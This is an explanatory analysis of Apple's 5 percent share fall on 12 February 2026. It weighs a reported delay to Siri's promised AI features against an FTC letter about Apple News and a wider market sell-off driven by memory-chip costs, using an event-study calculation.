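# Apple's February 2026 share fall and its promise of a smarter Siri in 2026

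## The promised Siri upgrade and the events of 11 and 12 February 2026

On 11 February 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple's upgrade of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, had run into problems in testing and might miss the software update planned for March. Apple had announced the upgrade in June 2024 and had already postponed it once. On 12 February, Apple's shares fell 5 percent, their biggest one-day drop since April 2025. Apple told the business news channel CNBC the same day that the new Siri was still on track to launch in 2026, according to CNBC's Jennifer Elias, as cited in MacDailyNews' *Apple says new LLM Siri is still on track to launch* (2026).

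Two disputes followed, one about what caused the fall and the other about how much to trust a short assurance from a company that had already missed its own timetable. Besides the Siri news, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission had written to Apple that Wednesday about alleged political bias in its news app, and the wider stock market also fell on Thursday. Apple did release the features in September 2026, but only as a beta, a version given to users before its maker considers it finished. They were part of a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI, which Apple (2026) had announced in June. Both disputes depend on what Apple had promised and how precisely.

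### The three features

Siri dates from 2011, and heise's *Apple comments on renewed Siri delay* describes its improvements since then as very gentle and says users still complain about how well it understands them. The larger change was meant to come with Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that Apple (2024) introduced on 10 June at WWDC, its yearly developer conference. Some of the Siri changes in that announcement were modest, such as typing a request instead of speaking it. Three went much further, and "the smarter Siri" here refers to those three.

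The first is personal context, which means Siri can draw on information already on the user's device. One of Apple's examples was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" To answer it, Siri has to find the flight details in the user's data, check them against live flight tracking and work out an arrival time.

Onscreen awareness lets Siri use whatever is on the display. For example, when a friend texts a new address, the user can say, "Add this address to his contact card." Siri must then work out which address the user means and whose card to change.

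Actions inside apps let Siri operate both Apple's own apps and those of other companies. Apple's example was "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." That request also needs some personal context, since Siri has to know which photos come from the barbecue and who Malia is. Reliability matters more for such requests than for timers or trivia questions, because a misunderstanding can send somebody the wrong photos.

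### What Apple promised, and when

In June 2024 Apple said that Apple Intelligence would arrive as a beta that autumn, in US English, and that some features would follow "over the course of the next year", which, read literally, meant by about June 2025. It gave no separate date for the three features. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, later said of the company's expectations at the time, "We thought by December, and if not, we figured by spring," in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025).

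Apple released the first set of Apple Intelligence features on 28 October 2024. In that day's press release, Apple (2024) said that many more were "rolling out in the coming months", including personal context, onscreen awareness and the new in-app actions. None of these three had arrived by the end of December.

On Friday 7 March 2025 Apple postponed the more personalized Siri features. Its spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy said in a statement to the technology writer John Gruber that the work was "going to take us longer than we thought" and that Apple now anticipated "rolling them out in the coming year". Gruber printed the statement in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). The news site Axios received the same wording and published it in *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025).

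The statement gave no technical reason, but Federighi gave one three months later in the Tom's Guide interview. He said Apple had been developing two versions of the underlying architecture. Version one was working when the company prepared its 2024 conference, and Apple used it to build the first demonstrations. Engineers then spent months extending it to more in-app actions and better search, but found that more work would not bring it up to the quality Apple wanted. They moved to version two, and by his account Apple told the public as soon as it knew, in the spring of 2025. If that is right, Apple announced the features on the basis of a working prototype and with, in Federighi's words, "high confidence that we could deliver it".

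"The coming year" could have meant the rest of 2025 or the twelve months from March, as 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri’s delayed features won’t ship until 2026* (2025) pointed out. Federighi did not clear this up at the June 2025 conference, where he said only that Apple looked forward to "sharing more about it in the coming year", a weaker commitment than releasing the feature. Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide then asked Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, whether it was okay to say 2026. Federighi responded with the history of the delay. When Spoonauer asked again, Joswiak answered, "Yeah, that's what we said, yeah."

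Apple's public target of 2026 came from a reply to an interviewer, on the second attempt. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, made the target firmer on 31 July 2025, when he told investors that "we expect to release these features next year" (transcript in Six Colors, 2025). Nobody at Apple named a month. Federighi had said in June that the company would announce a date when it was ready to "seed" the software, or hand out test versions.

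The last public commitment before the February report came on 12 January 2026, in a joint statement with Google. Under a multi-year agreement, Apple would base the next generation of its own AI models, the Apple Foundation Models, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Those models would help power future features, including "a more personalized Siri coming this year" (Google, 2026). Apple said that, after careful evaluation, it had judged Google's technology the most capable foundation. This was a notable admission for a company that prefers to build its own components, and it gave outsiders a new reason to think Apple would overcome the earlier obstacles.

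Over nineteen months, the latest release date consistent with Apple's statements had moved from roughly June 2025 to 31 December 2026. Apple had never given a release window shorter than a year.

### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) cast doubt on this timetable. Its author, Mark Gurman, has a long record of obtaining Apple's plans before the company announces them. He relied on people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because the deliberations were private. The details below come from The Edge Singapore's reprint, *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* (Gurman, 2026).

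They told him that testing in recent weeks had turned up new problems. Siri did not always process requests properly, or took too long over them. Testers complained of inaccurate results, and a bug made Siri cut people off when they spoke quickly. There were also problems with complex requests that needed more processing time. The new Siri sometimes passed requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot, which Apple had already connected to the assistant, when Apple's own technology should have been able to handle them. As late as the end of 2025, internal versions had been so slow that people on the project expected a delay of months.

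Two of the three features were among those likely to be delayed. Gurman thought personal context was especially likely to be late. His example, finding a podcast that a friend had recommended in an old text message, closely resembles one Apple had used in June 2024. The most advanced in-app actions were also behind schedule. They were meant to let a user tell Siri, in a single spoken command, to find an image, edit it and send it to a contact. Employees had early versions of these features that did not work reliably in all cases. Gurman did not single out the third feature, onscreen awareness, as late.

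Apple releases a major version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, each September and smaller updates through the year. It had planned the Siri features for iOS 26.4, due in March, but was now working to spread them over later versions, which could push some to iOS 26.5 in May and others to iOS 27 in September. As evidence, Gurman reported that Apple had told engineers to test the new features on iOS 26.5, and that internal copies of that update included a notice describing Siri enhancements. Those copies also had a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of the personal-data feature. Gurman took this as a sign that Apple was considering releasing the feature with a warning that it was unfinished.

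He reported that Apple had tested two further additions, a web search tool and custom image generation, on both iOS 26.4 and 26.5, so some of the new Siri could still have arrived in March. He wrote that the plans might change again. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

The cause of the faults is unclear. The assistant ran on a new architecture, known internally as Linwood, and on Apple models that now incorporated Gemini technology. Heise presumed that integrating the Gemini models had caused the new problems. Siegler (2026), in *Apple Cannot Be Sirious*, similarly suspected that swapping one model for another might break many small things, and noted that the first results had seemed due oddly soon after the Google agreement. Gurman suggested that Apple's strict privacy rules might be slowing the personal-data features. That would explain delays, but not the bug that cut off users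 who spoke quickly.

Gurman's article relied on unnamed sources, so how far to trust it depends partly on his record. He had reported on delays to the same features a year earlier, and Gruber (2026), who is often critical of Apple coverage, wrote that this earlier reporting "turned out to be exactly right". Apple had not disputed any particular point.

### An internal target and a public promise

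Apple had publicly promised the new Siri for 2026, without committing to March. According to Gurman, the company had set an internal target of March 2026, tied to iOS 26.4, and still held to it in January. Executives had insisted internally that the upgrade, announced in June 2024, must not slip past spring 2026, and they had still been planning to unveil it in February. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* (2026) also distinguishes the public timeline from the reported plan for iOS 26.4.

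The Bloomberg report did not describe a broken public promise, since March, May and September are all in 2026, but it did describe a delay of two to six months from what people following the company expected. Siegler traced those expectations to Gurman's earlier articles, which had led the market to look for the new Siri in iOS 26.4 and had named the week of 23 February for the release of a test version. Investors were therefore reacting to a delay in a schedule they knew only from leaks. Their reaction was not foolish, because a company's internal schedule, if the leaks are accurate, is better information about its progress than a promise with eleven months left to run.

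### From the report to the close of trading

Bloomberg's page has a time stamp of 7:53 pm UTC on Wednesday 11 February, or 2:53 pm in New York. The story must have appeared slightly earlier, because it already describes the market's response and gives a share price from 2:52 pm. Apple's shares had been up by as much as 2.4 percent that day, but by 2:52 pm the gain had shrunk to 1.1 percent, at $276.71. It fell below 0.6 percent at one point, according to Wallstreetcn's *Apple's new Siri release delayed again* (2026), before the shares recovered a little to close at $275.50, almost 0.7 percent higher than on Tuesday. Investors had more than an hour of normal trading to respond to the news.

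The daily prices below are from the table published by Stock Alarm, a share-price service.

| Day | Open | High | Low | Close | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February | $274.89 | $275.37 | $272.94 | $273.68 | 34.4 million |
| Wednesday 11 February | $274.70 | $280.18 | $274.45 | $275.50 | 51.9 million |
| Thursday 12 February | $275.59 | $275.72 | $260.18 | $261.73 | 81.1 million |

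The share prices show that the 5 percent fall happened on Thursday, though some accounts put it on Wednesday, the day of the report. The shares opened on Thursday nine cents above Wednesday's close, so the whole loss came during the trading day. *Apple stock just suffered its worst day in 10 months* (2026), from the finance site Finbold, describes an apparently strong start on Thursday thanks to good sales figures from China, but any early gain was slight, since the day's high was only 22 cents above the previous close.

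Sources also differ slightly on the closing price. MEXC's *Apple (AAPL) Stock Gets Slammed 5% on Double Dose of Bad News* (2026) gives $261.82, but $261.73 is better supported. Stock Alarm and StatMuse's separate price table both give that figure, as does Munene's *Apple (AAPL) Stock Falls on New Timeline for Siri 2.0*, which attributes the day's trading volume to Apple's investor relations data.

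Apple's shares fell from $275.50 to $261.73, a drop of $13.77, or 5.0 percent, which wiped out their gain for the year. Apple had 14,681,140,000 shares on 16 January, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The fall therefore cut its market value by about $202 billion, from roughly $4.04 trillion to $3.84 trillion. Wallstreetcn's *AI panic spreads, tech stocks drag down US stocks again* (2026) gave the same figure for the loss that evening.

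## Three explanations of the fall: the Siri delay, the FTC letter and a falling market

According to Wallstreetcn, commentators mainly attributed Apple's loss that evening to the reported Siri delay and the letter from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. CNBC put both in its headline. But most technology shares fell on Thursday, so part of Apple's fall may have had little to do with either.

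The table below compares Apple with the wider market. The percentages for the four indexes are calculated from the closing levels and point changes in the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 2/12/2026* (2026). The Roundhill Magnificent Seven ETF serves as a measure of the seven largest technology companies, often called the Magnificent Seven. It gives equal weight to Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, as Clark explains in *Amazon Joins Microsoft in Bear Market. Why Mag 7 Stocks Are Struggling* (2026). The fund fell 2.2 percent on Thursday, according to TheStreet Pro.

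| Index, fund or company | Change on 12 February |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.57% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1.34% |
| Nasdaq composite (technology-heavy) | −2.03% |
| Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | −2.01% |
| Magnificent Seven fund | −2.2% |
| Apple | −5.0% |
| The other six, on average | about −1.7% |

The last row is an estimate. If seven equally weighted shares fall by an average of 2.2 percent, their falls add up to 15.4 points. Apple accounts for 5, which leaves 10.4 for the other six. The weights drift between the fund's resets, so the true average may differ slightly. All seven companies closed lower, but Apple fell about three times as far as the average of the others.

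### The Siri delay

People who blame Siri start from that gap. Rani Molla makes the fullest version of their argument in *Apple doesn't have an AI spending problem*, an article for Sherwood News, which the stockbroker Robinhood owns. Investors selling technology shares at the time were usually worried that the big companies were spending too much on AI, and Molla noted that this hardly applied to Apple. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion that year, according to a Reuters report in RTHK's *Wall Street slumps as AI concerns persist* (2026), and nobody knew whether they would earn that money back.

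Apple had stayed out of that race. Its capital spending had fallen in the latest quarter, and it had just reported its best quarter ever without a fully working AI product. Most of its business is hardware, so AI programs that might replace software threatened it less than they threatened pure software companies. For these reasons, Molla wrote, Apple had largely avoided earlier sell-offs over AI. It was therefore odd that Apple fell hardest in this one.

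Molla attributed the fall to the opposite problem, that Apple was "under-delivering" on AI, and wrote that investors were worried about it "falling behind" rather than "burning cash." The agreement with Google in January should have given Apple better AI at little cost. Another delay so soon afterwards suggested that Apple had trouble turning good technology into a finished product, which money and a partner might not solve.

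To show how much was at stake, Molla cited Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, who had suggested that making money from AI could add $75 to $100 to Apple's share price in the "coming few years". That would be an increase of 27 to 36 percent from Wednesday's close of $275.50, or $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in market value. With so much depending on AI, a fall of $13.77 a share on bad news about Apple's main AI product doesn't seem absurd.

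Even if the share price already included all of the gain Ives predicted, a six-month delay would explain at most about a third of the fall. For investors who discount future gains at 10 percent a year, waiting six months longer for $75 to $100 lowers the value of a share by about $3.50 to $4.65. To explain the full $13.77 fall by lost confidence instead, investors would have had to lower their estimate of the chance that the gain would come at all by roughly 14 to 18 percentage points. So the explanation works best if investors took the Bloomberg report more as evidence about Apple's competence than about timing. Molla read it in much the same way, writing that Apple's record so far was "not inspiring any confidence". Ives's figure is a forecast by an analyst who was optimistic about Apple's AI prospects, and nobody knows how much of it the share price already included.

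Molla also cited a JPMorgan estimate that retail investors, meaning individuals who trade with their own money, had sold $539 million more of Apple's shares than they had bought since the start of the year. That was more than double the figure for the next most sold company. Molla thought they were reacting to momentum, which Apple's AI story lacked. The ranking is good evidence that small investors had turned against Apple, but weaker evidence about Thursday's fall, because the selling had built up over six weeks, most of them before the Bloomberg report. Net retail selling for the year to date also equaled only about a fortieth of Thursday's trading, when investors traded 81.1 million Apple shares worth more than $21 billion.

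Another reason to look at Apple's own news is that its shares had stopped moving in step with those of other technology companies. Semafor's *Apple survives AI 'whack-a-mole'* (2026) reported six days after the fall that their correlation with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, was at its lowest since 2006. Semafor treated this as good news for Apple, because investors kept swinging between fears that AI spending would never pay off and that AI would destroy existing software businesses, and Apple was not obviously exposed to either risk. But the low correlation also makes a general fall in technology shares a less plausible explanation for Apple's worst day in ten months. It doesn't show which piece of Apple news mattered, the Siri delay or the FTC letter.

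Heise attributed the fall mainly to Siri. It described a "stock market earthquake" after the report of another delay, and added that the FTC's complaint "did the rest".

### The FTC letter

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made his letter to Tim Cook public in a post on X on Wednesday. Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) reported it at 5:07 pm New York time, about an hour after the stock market closed. Dow Jones Newswires distributed the FTC's subsequent press release as *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson Issues Warning Letter to Apple* (2026) at 10:30 on Thursday morning. The letter was therefore fresh news for Thursday's regular trading, unlike the Siri report.

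The FTC letter was about Apple News, an app that comes with the iPhone and iPad and collects articles from many publishers. Ferguson cited reports that the app systematically promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed more conservative ones. The reports came from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. It had looked at the top 20 stories in the app's morning edition on each day of January, 620 in all, and found none from a right-leaning outlet. The Associated Press' *Trump's FTC chairman chides Apple boss Tim Cook* (2026) lists Fox News, the New York Post, the Daily Wire and Breitbart News among the missing outlets. The study classed the Associated Press itself as "leftist", along with NBC News, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

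The finding depends on how one classifies outlets. In *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, an article on the legal and economics site Truth on the Market, Gilman (2026) pointed out that the group relied on ratings by AllSides, a company that rates news outlets from left to right. AllSides rates The Wall Street Journal as "Center", so a Journal story would not have counted as right-leaning. Gilman, a lawyer who considers such ratings highly subjective, also looked at the app on two days in March and found a mixture of sources, including Fox News. That was more than five weeks after the letter, and Apple could have changed its choices by then, so the check doesn't refute a count made in January.

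The FTC has no power to make a news app politically balanced, and Ferguson said so, writing that "the FTC is not the speech police". He relied instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a passage that the FTC quoted in its press release, Ferguson described three ways in which favoring some political viewpoints over others might break that law:

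- The practice might contradict the app's own terms of service, so that Apple would be misleading its customers about what they were getting.
- It might go against what customers reasonably expect. Apple's silence about it would then be a "material omission", meaning that it had left out something important to them.
- It might cause customers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit to them or to competition outweighed.

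The first two are based on deception, and the third is the law's test for an unfair practice. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz summarized the theory similarly, saying that featuring more liberal than conservative articles would be illegal if Apple claimed to present the news without ideological favoritism, or if its customers reasonably expected it to.

That case would be hard to win. Gilman found no promise of political neutrality or balance in the terms of service, and Apple disclaims any promise that the service will be free of errors. To prove a deceptive omission, the FTC would have to establish what readers expected and what exactly Apple should have told them. Apple could also invoke the First Amendment. Ferguson argued that free speech has never covered material misrepresentation to consumers, citing a case against POM Wonderful, which had advertised that its pomegranate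 products could treat or prevent heart disease. Gilman replied that POM had made false claims about a product, whereas choosing which stories to feature is editorial judgment, which the Supreme Court has strongly protected.

The FTC had not begun any enforcement action either. Ferguson "encouraged" Cook to review the terms of service, check that the app's selection of articles was consistent with them and, if it wasn't, "take corrective action swiftly". In its press release, the FTC presented the letter as a reminder of Apple's obligations and announced no lawsuit or fine. Gilman thought the charitable interpretation was that the letter was political posturing and no enforcement would follow.

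A news app is a small part of Apple's business, but an investor could still have sold out of worry about what the letter might lead to. Ferguson noted in it that the FTC brings law-enforcement actions, according to TheWrap's *FTC Accuses Apple News of Promoting ‘Left-Wing News Outlets’*. Gilman's less charitable interpretation was "jawboning", in which an official uses the implied threat of an investigation to get what the law doesn't allow him to demand. If that was Ferguson's purpose, the weakness of the legal case would have given Apple's shareholders limited comfort, because a company can spend years under investigation even if it wins in court.

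The letter also suggested that Apple's standing with the Trump administration was worse than investors had thought. Cook had attended Donald Trump's second inauguration, but the Associated Press remarked that this had not spared him. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), the part of the Media Research Center that published the study, Ferguson wrote the letter after Trump had reshared a New York Post article about the study. Senator Blackburn's office echoed Ferguson's concerns in a follow-up letter and stressed that Apple installs the app on its devices automatically. Apple imports most of the devices it sells in America and therefore depends on trade policy, so a quarrel with Washington could cost it money outside its news business.

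An advertising lawyer writing for Frankfurt Kurnit saw the letter as part of a change at the FTC. The agency had earlier warned Alphabet about Gmail's spam filter, saying it caught Republican fundraising emails and let Democratic ones through. The lawyer expected more surprises and wrote that the action against Apple was "already sending shockwaves". The lawyer also noted that Apple's share price plunged the same day, but offered no evidence that the letter was the reason.

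On Thursday, Apple reassured CNBC about Siri but had not responded to the Associated Press about the letter. That may have left investors with no sense of how the company would handle the complaint. Molla nevertheless briefly dismissed the letter as something retail traders were not reacting to.

### A falling market and dearer memory chips

Events elsewhere in the market also gave investors plenty of reasons to sell. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the stockbroker Interactive Brokers, told Wallstreetcn that investors had spent three years mostly asking which companies AI would help, but by February 2026 were looking for the ones it would hurt. Software shares had fallen first. That week the selling spread to companies that manage and broker commercial property, because investors thought AI could do much of their research and pricing. It then spread to trucking companies after Algorhythm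 Holdings launched an AI platform for that industry.

AppLovin, which makes advertising software, fell 19.7 percent on Thursday despite reporting a larger profit than analysts had expected, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, Choe's (2026) report for the Associated Press. The S&P 500 had its second-worst day since Thanksgiving. Investors moved into assets they considered safer. Walmart rose 3.8 percent, and heavy buying of government bonds pushed the ten-year US Treasury yield down from 4.18 to 4.10 percent.

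Apple doesn't fit easily into a story about companies that AI will replace, but investors could have sold its shares simply because they were easy to sell, without any opinion about Siri or the FTC. That evening Reuters quoted Dizard, a market commentator, who said that a sharp fall in Cisco, the maker of networking equipment, had probably encouraged investors to sell very large and liquid shares such as Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon. Investors can trade a lot of a liquid share quickly without moving the price much. Fund managers who want to reduce their risk quickly often sell whatever is easiest to sell, and few shares are easier to sell than Apple's.

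Dennis DeBusschere, chief market strategist at 22V Research, likewise described Thursday's trading as broad deleveraging, in which investors cut positions they financed with borrowed money. Wallstreetcn added that computer-driven selling made the day's swings larger. These accounts help explain why Apple fell with the rest of the market, but not why it fell so much further than Nvidia or Amazon, which are also very easy to sell.

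The reason for Cisco's fall might explain Apple's. Cisco had reported its results after the market closed on Wednesday. Its profit and revenue beat analysts' expectations, but it forecast an adjusted gross margin of 65.5 to 66.5 percent for the current quarter, according to Cisco's results. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making and delivering a product. Reuters' *Cisco posts quarterly gross margin below estimates, shares fall* (2026) linked the disappointing margin to a worldwide rise in memory chip prices. Cisco's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading and were down 12.3 percent by Thursday's close.

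Memory had become expensive because of AI. Data centers need enormous amounts of it, and technology companies were building so many that these centers had absorbed much of the world's supply. Chipmakers earn more from data centers than from makers of consumer devices, so they supply data centers first, and phone and computer makers compete for what is left. Those companies can raise their prices and risk losing customers, or keep them the same and earn less on each device. If the shortage is bad enough, they may not be able to build as many devices as they could sell.

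Lenovo, the world's largest maker of personal computers, warned on Thursday that the memory shortage was putting pressure on its PC shipments. Its chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, said it had raised prices to offset the cost of memory, according to Reuters' *China's Lenovo warns of PC shipment pressure from memory shortage* (2026). Shares in two other computer makers, Dell and HP, then fell 9.2 and 4.5 percent.

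Memory and storage suppliers rose that day, even though the main index of chip companies lost 2.5 percent. SanDisk, which makes flash memory, gained 5.2 percent, and the memory maker Micron gained nearly 0.9 percent. The data storage makers Seagate and Western Digital rose 5.9 and 3.8 percent. If investors had simply been selling technology shares, memory suppliers should have fallen too. The pattern looks more like investors working out who gains and who loses when memory becomes expensive.

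This is the best reply to Molla in defense of the market explanation. Apple makes most of its money from devices that contain memory, while Microsoft and Meta, beside which it looks like an exception, make most of theirs from software and advertising. Apple's 5 percent fall is unremarkable beside HP and Dell. Wallstreetcn reported that suppliers of flash memory, which stores a phone's photos and apps, were signaling price increases that could squeeze Apple's margins in particular. The comparison with HP has limits, because Apple is so large and profitable that it can probably bargain harder with its suppliers and absorb more of the cost.

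Apple's investors had been worrying about memory prices for weeks before Cisco's forecast. By 29 January, Apple's shares had fallen about 10 percent from their 2 December high as investors tried to judge how much memory prices would hurt its profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Results to Give Clues on How Hard Memory Prices Are Biting* (2026). The shares had just fallen for an eighth week in a row. Clark, writing for Barron's the morning after the February fall, blamed the loss of Apple's recent gains on concerns about memory prices and slow progress on Siri, and did not mention the FTC.

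Later events showed that the fear was reasonable. On 25 June 2026, Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads, and its shares fell 5.2 percent during the day's trading, MacDailyNews reported in *Apple stock is Thursday's worst DOW performer* (2026). On 31 July they fell nearly 10 percent after the company gave a disappointing forecast and had trouble getting enough components, with AI data centers again straining supply. That drop erased about $400 billion, roughly twice the loss in February, and was Apple's worst day since March 2020, MacDailyNews reported in *Apple loses some $400 billion in a single trading day* (2026). Investors in February could not have known this, but they could reasonably have sold Apple's shares on Cisco's forecast and Lenovo's warning alone, both less than a day old.

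## How much of the fall the Siri report can explain

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a company's own news from the movement of the whole market. They estimate how much the share price would normally have moved, given how the market moved that day, and subtract that from how much it actually moved. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method back to a 1933 study of stock splits. If investors are rational, a share's price changes as soon as they learn something new, so a researcher can estimate how much the news changed the company's value without waiting years to see how the business turns out.

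### The calculation for 12 February

The result is the abnormal return, the part of a share's daily move that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + share beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's average daily gain or loss when the market doesn't move. Share beta is how far the share usually moves, in percent, when the market moves by one percent. Researchers normally estimate both from the months before the event, so that the event can't distort the estimates. MacKinlay mentions 120 trading days as a possible period and uses 250 in a worked example.

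Alpha hardly matters over a single day, because even a share that beat the market by 10 percent a year would have an alpha of only about 0.04 percent a day. Share beta matters much more, and estimates of it vary with the period and index used. TradingView's *AAPL Daily Chart Analysis* gave Apple a share beta of 1.32 in mid-February 2026.

Apple's shares fell 5.0 percent on 12 February, and the S&P 500 fell 1.57 percent. With a share beta of 1.25, the market's fall accounts for 1.25 × 1.57, or about 2.0 percentage points of Apple's fall, leaving 3.0 points unexplained. The table repeats the calculation for other share betas and converts the results to dollars, using Apple's market value of about $4.04 trillion at the previous day's close.

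| Share beta | Expected from the market | Abnormal return | Unexplained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8% | −4.2% | $170 billion |
| 1 | −1.6% | −3.4% | $139 billion |
| 1.25 | −2.0% | −3.0% | $123 billion |
| 1.32 (TradingView) | −2.1% | −2.9% | $118 billion |
| 1.5 | −2.4% | −2.6% | $107 billion |

The row for a share beta of 1 uses a shortcut that MacKinlay recommends only when the real beta can't be estimated. The row for 0.5 is included because Apple's shares had recently stopped moving in step with those of other technology companies, as Semafor reported that month. A beta estimated over a longer period could therefore be too high for February 2026, and the market would then explain less of the fall. Still, for any beta from 1 to 1.5, the market accounts for between a third and a half of Apple's loss, so bad news about Apple can't explain the full $202 billion, as the simplest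 version of the headlines had it doing.

An unexplained fall of 3 percent is large for Apple, though not extraordinary. New York University's V-Lab *Apple Inc APARCH Volatility Analysis* forecast volatility of 24.45 percent a year for Apple on 11 February. Dividing by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent a day. AlphaQuery's *Apple Inc. (AAPL)* measured volatility of 20.8 percent a year over the 150 trading days to 20 March, or about 1.3 percent a day. The unexplained fall was around twice these daily standard deviations. This somewhat understates how unusual it was, because the standard deviations include Apple's response to the market, which the 3 percent excludes.

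### What else is in the 3 percent

The formula removes only the market's effect, so this remainder combines the effects of the Bloomberg report, the FTC letter, worries about memory prices and sales by investors who wanted cash. It shouldn't be attributed to the Siri report alone. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* describes abnormal returns as "a descriptive object", distinct from a causal claim. They measure how far a share departed from its usual relation to the market, whatever the reason.

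The damage from the Siri report could also exceed the remainder, because the remainder includes the effect of any good news. Apple's reassurance to CNBC and the good sales figures from China may each have helped the shares a little. If so, the combined bad news lowered the shares by more than 3 percent.

The effect of memory prices is the hardest to remove. MacKinlay found that adding an industry index to the formula usually improves it very little, but makes the most difference when the companies under study share an industry. Apple belongs both with the big technology companies and with the makers of computers and phones. Comparing it with the other six of the Magnificent Seven, which fell by about 1.7 percent on average on 12 February, leaves 3.3 percentage points of its fall to explain, but comparing it with HP, which fell 4.5 percent, leaves only half a point.

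HP fell about 3 points further than the S&P 500. It is a poor stand-in for Apple, since it has much less power over its suppliers, but if fears about memory hurt Apple even a third as much, they would account for about one of Apple's 3 unexplained points. That would leave about two for Siri, the FTC letter and everything else.

Researchers usually deal with this problem by studying many events, so that unrelated news about any one company largely averages out. MacKinlay's example covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. When earnings fell more than 2.5 percent short of analysts' forecasts, the company's shares had an average abnormal return of about −0.7 percent that day.

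Averaging over many cases can also separate the effects of two kinds of news that often arrive together. In the late 1960s, Eugene Fama and colleagues studied stock splits after removing the effect of dividend increases announced at the same time. Nobody can do that for Apple on 12 February, because there was only one such day. MacKinlay writes that tests with a single event "are not likely to be useful". If a share's daily moves have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, even news that lowered the price by 3 percent would pass the usual test of statistical significance only about half the time.

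### The timing of the news

The formula can't show how much of the remainder each cause accounts for, but the timing of the news helps a little. Investors learned about Siri on Wednesday afternoon, while the market was open, and about the FTC letter only after it closed.

The exact minute the Bloomberg report first appeared is unclear, because the version stamped 2:53 pm is an update, which Bloomberg marks with "(1)" in the headline. Any estimate of the immediate reaction is therefore approximate, since it depends on Apple's share price just before the report appeared.

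Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, estimated on X that afternoon that Apple had fallen 1.2 percent on the report, while the Nasdaq had fallen 0.3 percent (Gairola, 2026, *Gene Munster Says Apple Stock Sliding After New Siri Delay*). The 1.2 percent matches Apple's fall from its high for the day, $280.18, to the $276.71 that Bloomberg quoted. If Munster measured from the high, his estimate may be a little too large, because some of the decline could have come before the report.

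If Apple normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq, the Siri report immediately lowered the share price by about 0.9 percent, which is roughly $2.50 a share, or $37 billion in market value. The shares kept falling until the close, but the whole drop from the day's high to the closing price was only $4.68 a share, or 1.7 percent.

These amounts are about what one would expect if investors saw the report only as a delay. Dan Ives predicted gains from AI, and a six-month wait for them would lower the value of a share by at most about $4.65. On Wednesday afternoon, then, investors seem to have valued Apple less because of the delay, without losing much faith in the product. Munster instead read the small drop as a sign that investors had never expected much from the product.

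Rani Molla's two articles treated Apple's lack of AI differently, though the facts about Siri had barely changed between them. On Wednesday, *Apple stock takes a hit on report it’s pushing back AI Siri* said only that Apple's shares had lost part of a gain of more than 2 percent, and added that record iPhone sales didn't appear to be suffering from a lack of AI. After the shares fell on Thursday, Molla blamed the company's worst day in ten months on its poor execution on AI.

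The table gives the sequence in New York time.

| Time | Event | Apple's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, before 2:52 pm | Bloomberg reports the Siri delay | $276.71 at 2:52 pm, down from a high of $280.18 |
| Wednesday, 4:00 pm | The market closes | $275.50 |
| Wednesday, 5:07 pm | Bloomberg Law reports the FTC letter | $275.90 in after-hours trading |
| Thursday, 9:30 am | The market opens | $275.59 |
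| Thursday, 10:30 am | Dow Jones distributes the FTC's press release | between $275.72 and $260.18 |
| Thursday, 4:00 pm | The market closes | $261.73 |

Gairola's article gives Apple's after-hours price that evening as $275.90, but not the time of the trade. After-hours trading is also thin, so small price moves then mean little. Thursday's opening price is better evidence because far more investors trade at the open.

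### Quick pricing or a delayed reaction

If investors price news within minutes, as the event study assumes, the Siri report had nearly all its effect on the share price by Wednesday's close and explains almost none of Thursday's 5 percent fall. Apple is one of the most heavily traded companies in the world, and professional investors watch Bloomberg's headlines all day. They had more than an hour to sell before Wednesday's close, but the shares ended the day higher than on Tuesday.

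By the time the market opened on Thursday, the FTC letter had been public for more than sixteen hours, and Cisco had published its disappointing forecast the previous afternoon. Apple nevertheless opened nine cents above Wednesday's close. If the assumption that investors price news quickly rules out the Siri report as a cause, it also rules out the letter and the memory news from Cisco. The FTC's press release came out during trading, but it mainly repeated a letter that investors could already read. Applied strictly, the assumption therefore leaves nearly all of Apple's unexplained fall without a cause. Some investors either reacted late to something they already knew or sold for reasons that had little to do with news about Apple.

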